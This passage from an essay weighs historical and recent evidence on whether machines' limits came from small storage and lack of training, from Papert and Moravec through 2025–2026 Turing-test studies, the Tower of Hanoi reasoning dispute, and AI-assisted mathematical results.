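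Seymour Papert, a mathematician working on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this criticism in an angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He complained that Dreyfus paid no attention to the size of computers. Even if the failures had shown that the tasks were too hard for existing computers, Papert argued, Dreyfus should have asked how a machine with a thousand or a million times their capacity would perform. Dreyfus had instead drawn conclusions about all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade of computer technology". Turing had used machines of this kind twenty years earlier to refute generalisations from looms, but now they were the small, unrepresentative sample.

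Papert also told a story about Dreyfus, who had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost badly. When a newsletter reprinted the game with his remark, Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. That defence is fair, but someone who said in 1940 that all machines did simple jobs was also stating a fact, and concluding that machines cannot do more requires a prediction. Papert's point about capacity also has a gap, since asking whether a bigger computer would do better is not evidence that it would.

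### Yudkowsky on judging by present tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, made an argument similar to Turing's in 2017, but about research tools instead of storage. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he argues that no event will make everyone agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the general abilities of a human mind, is about to arrive. Researchers who thought AGI was decades away typically said that they did not know how to build it, that current results took enormous effort and that current systems were still stupid. Yudkowsky objected that these are facts about present methods, and that the future will have different tools.

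Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years it takes before one graduate student can do in a week everything the research community can currently do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. Researchers at the frontier will not notice the work getting easier, because their employers pay them to work on whatever is still hard. Yudkowsky concludes that how hard the work feels to them is a poor guide to how far away AGI is.

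Yudkowsky's historical examples involve people who knew their subject far better than Turing's man who has seen thousands of machines. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he supervised one. Yudkowsky also describes questioning a panel of well-known AI researchers, who mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions. He took this as a sign that their confidence about the distant future did not come from any worked-out model of progress.

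Yudkowsky is as cautious as Dreyfus about early successes. He argues that the first impressive tasks computers manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so a success may mainly show that the task was easier than it looked.

In a MetaFilter discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), one reader objected that AI had had "the exact opposite problem", since it had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. This fairly describes forecasts like McCarthy's, and it reveals a bias in Yudkowsky's examples. Aeroplanes and nuclear reactors were eventually built, so anyone who called them distant shortly beforehand was bound to be wrong. His list omits inventions that experts expected soon but that did not appear. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by saying that people also predicted fifty years when an invention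 really was fifty years away, and that the two situations feel the same to the people in them. The overoptimistic forecasts support his claim that people cannot judge how far off an invention is, but they also mean that the Wright brothers' mistake is no reason to expect an intelligent machine soon.

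## Whether larger and trained machines lost the old limits

Turing blamed the old machines' limits on small storage and a lack of teaching. Some machines today have extensive training and about ten billion times as much storage as ENIAC. His explanation would be doubtful if these machines still had the old limits, and is at least partly right if they have lost them, although much besides storage has changed since the 1940s.

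### Moravec's estimate of the power required

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Hans Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed the slow progress of AI on underpowered computers. He wrote that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second). Funding had fallen, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. He thought AI had "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years.

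To estimate how much power a humanlike machine would need, Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because programs for robot vision did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. For memory he allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, or about 8 × 10^14 bits in total.

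Going from the retina to the whole brain is the doubtful step. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his estimate for the whole brain was 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s and 10^13 in the 1980s. It rose to 10^14 when he scaled by volume instead of neuron count.

He expected home computers to have this power before 2030, and he was about right on speed. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000, performs roughly 10^14 arithmetic operations per second, though it is less flexible than the general-purpose computer he had in mind. The card has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about one three-thousandth of his figure, so he was far too optimistic there.

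A correct forecast about hardware does not show that weak hardware was what held AI back. Moravec's best evidence that it did is computer chess. The game was prestigious, so manufacturers lent chess programmers their largest machines during the decades when other AI fields were confined to 1 MIPS. Those fields made little progress, while chess programs improved steadily from 1956 until Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. But chess may suit computers unusually well, and Moravec also credits "a handful of good ideas". John McCarthy, his former adviser, believed that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. In a 1998 exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer. If it did, he argued, giving supercomputers to a few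 researchers and firing all the rest ought to speed it up greatly.

Moravec also noticed that training became more useful as machines grew. At 1 MIPS, programmers carefully wrote the best vision programs by hand. At 100 MIPS, programs had so many adjustable numbers that a learning procedure set them better than programmers could. Programs for reading printed text changed in the same way, and later ones learned unusual typefaces from examples. This supports Turing, who wanted his machines to have both a large store and an education, but it also makes it hard to say how much size and training each contributed.

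### Turing's forecast of 10^9 digits

Turing's estimate was much lower than Moravec's. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He knew of estimates of the brain's capacity from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, leaned toward the lower ones, and thought that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. For comparison, he put the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 binary digits.

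Turing considered the problem "mainly one of programming". At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, about sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job if they never threw anything away. (Working every day, they would produce about 1.1 × 10^9 digits.) He thought a faster method was desirable and proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind, then educating it.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with large language models, which are programs that produce text and whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, adjusted during training. Each interrogator questioned a person and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes. Students and paid online participants played 1,023 games. The researchers told some models to adopt the persona of a young introvert who knows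 internet culture and uses slang. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

| Machine | Interrogators chose it as the human | Interrogators were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

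Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the human, and only the two models with a persona passed in both groups of participants. Turing's forecast was less demanding, since it allowed interrogators to be right up to 70 per cent of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this figure was a prediction, not the criterion for passing. GPT-4.5 and Llama met the forecast even without a persona, except among the students, who were right slightly more than 70 per cent of the time. The forecast does not set a very high standard, as ELIZA missed it by only seven points.

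Llama's developer, Meta, has published its 405 billion parameters. At the normal 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, which is 6,500 times Turing's figure. They would still take up 1,600 times his figure if compressed to 4 bits each. But even the 16-bit total is less than a hundredth of what Moravec allowed for a brain, although he was estimating the needs of a machine that could also see and move.

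Newer models have also done well. When Jones and Bergen repeated the test with fifteen-minute conversations, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, Llama in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish test in which the judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The researchers had expected the language and culture to give the machine away.

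Evidence for smaller models is weaker. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants compared real social-media discussions with simulated ones, and Llama 3 70B imitated the real ones better than GPT-4o did. But the participants could not ask questions, and even Llama 3 70B has about 1.1 × 10^12 bits. A model of 10^9 bits could hold only about 60 million 16-bit parameters, and none of these experiments tested one that small.

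GPT-4 failed when Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could. Only one participant mistook it for the human. The model and conditions differed from those of the successful tests, so the results are compatible, but passing evidently depends on more than the general type of machine.

Turing was therefore right that a large, educated machine could play the game, but he was wrong about how much storage it would need, and his date was about 25 years too early. Llama's trillions of digits were learned in training rather than written by hand. But storage cannot explain all of the results, because the same models did much better with a persona than without one. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which needs a tiny fraction of the storage.

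The persona also gives defenders of objection (c) some support, since people had to tell the models how to behave. When the instructions said only that they were in a Turing test and had to seem human, the models could not work out how to do it. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that they can appear humanlike but have less ability "to figure out what it would take", which is close to saying that they did not seem human of their own accord. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instruction, and that further training could build the same behaviour into a model.

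### The dispute over long puzzles

Some tests showed a limit that looked much more abrupt. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. The researchers used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river.

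Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. They tried each model 25 times at each puzzle size and allowed it up to 64,000 tokens, the words and word fragments in which models write. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero beyond a certain size. As the reasoning models approached that size, they began to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers inferred that extra reasoning could help only up to a point.

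*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the scoring treated an inability to print a very long answer as an inability to reason, and that some of the puzzles were impossible. The second point is certainly correct. Under the rules, six or more pairs can't cross the river in a boat that holds three, so a score of zero on those puzzles is no evidence that a model can't reason.

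Answer length explains less of the failure. If a move takes about ten tokens, a Tower of Hanoi solution for twelve disks fits within 64,000 tokens and one for thirteen does not. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models, defended Apple's paper in June 2025, arguing that models were already failing at eight disks, where the answer is short. Shojaee and colleagues had also found that giving a model the procedure for solving the puzzle did not help it.

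A small, constant error rate could account for much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete 255 moves without a mistake in about 77 per cent of attempts, and 1,023 moves in about 36 per cent. It will almost never complete the 32,767 moves needed for fifteen disks. The score falls to zero even though the model is no worse at any single move. A constant error rate would not explain why the models wrote out less of their working on harder puzzles.

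In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave a small, cheap language model the rule to follow and the current position, and asked it for only one move at a time. For each move they collected answers until one was several votes ahead of any other. If a model is right 99.9 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion.

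Both remedies left the model the same size. The *Comment* recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that generates the moves, and Meyerson's group built a structure around the model to keep track of the position and count votes. Someone who believes machines have built-in limits can fairly say that people designed this structure and supplied the rule, so the language model had not overcome its weakness. Turing would probably have counted the whole arrangement as one machine, since his definition of storage capacity covers everything a machine can record. On that view, a machine did the job, and its designers removed the limit by organising it better.

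Solving the Tower of Hanoi means applying a simple rule repeatedly without a slip, and a few lines of ordinary program do it perfectly. The reasoning models of early 2025 were bad at this kind of work, which the old machines did best, so whatever limited them was not the limit that objection (c) describes.

### New results in mathematics

A new mathematical result is better evidence against Sayers's complaint that machines never "produce variety of their own accord" than success at conversation or a known puzzle, which does not answer it. Nobody could have put the new result into the machine beforehand. Moravec describes an example from as early as 1996, when a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. EQP ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer. A machine with the power Moravec attributed to the brain could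 have carried out the same number of instructions in about a second and a half.

EQP searched for a proof of a statement that a person had already formulated. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had had a method this fast since 1995, but it relied on random choices, and for decades nobody knew whether an equally fast method could do without them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers checked, simplified and clarified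 the work.

This result is strong evidence against the subtle form of the objection, at least against its claim that machines produce nothing new. "Of their own accord" is harder to apply. A person presumably chose the problem, but graduate students also do much good work on problems that someone else chose. The result does not show that storage made the difference, since the model also had far more training and computing time than earlier machines.

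AI was less original in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. These curves are given by equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and the rank measures how rich a curve's supply of solutions in whole numbers and fractions is. Whether ranks can grow without limit is still unknown. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a Quanta Magazine article of November 2026, describes how AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 in about three months. The searches found new curves, but they used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. It would be rash to call this a permanent limit, since the spanning tree algorithm appeared in the same month.

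### Claims that the limits are built in

Some critics base their objection on how language models work, so more successes would not necessarily change their minds. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis*, Nguyen and Welch (2025) argue that researchers should not use these models to interpret interviews and similar material. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, choosing each based on the text so far, and they hold that it reproduces patterns in language without grasping what people mean. They regard the interpretation of meaning as "an inherently human capability". They argue that the limits come from the design common to all current models and "cannot be mitigated through technical improvements, prompt engineering, or scaling efforts". In a passage that Glessmer (2025) quotes, they add that recommending better prompts unfairly blames users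 for the technology's failures.

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, answers with Turing's 1950 replies and asks for a test of what the models produce. Other critics had already run such a test: they gave Microsoft's Copilot a whole set of interviews with parents and practitioners, asked it to do every stage of the analysis at once, and found that it had invented seven of its eight quotations. De Paoli gave GPT-4o the same interviews one at a time and had it do the analysis one stage at a time. He traced all 21 quotations in a sample to the interviews, though the model had shortened four. Many of its themes also resembled those of the original human researchers, but he judged the resemblance himself, mostly from the themes' names.

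As with the Tower of Hanoi, dividing up the task removed errors that might have looked like a property of the model. The experiment is good evidence that Copilot's invented quotations were not a built-in limit. It does not refute Nguyen and Welch's main claim, which is about meaning and, like Mays's objection about private experience, does not depend on how good the results are. Their claim that no improvement can help is much easier to test on a definite task, such as quoting an interview accurately.

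Machines can also improve without getting larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark falls about thirteenfold a year. Computer performance doubled every year in the late 1990s, the fastest period Moravec recorded. Even at that rate, hardware would explain only a twofold fall in cost each year, leaving a factor of more than six to other causes. Price competition may explain some of this, but better training and more efficient models probably explain much of it. In one case, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than eighteen months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent. McCarthy was right that better ideas can take the place of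 hardware, although the researchers who found these ideas had far more than 1 MIPS to work with.
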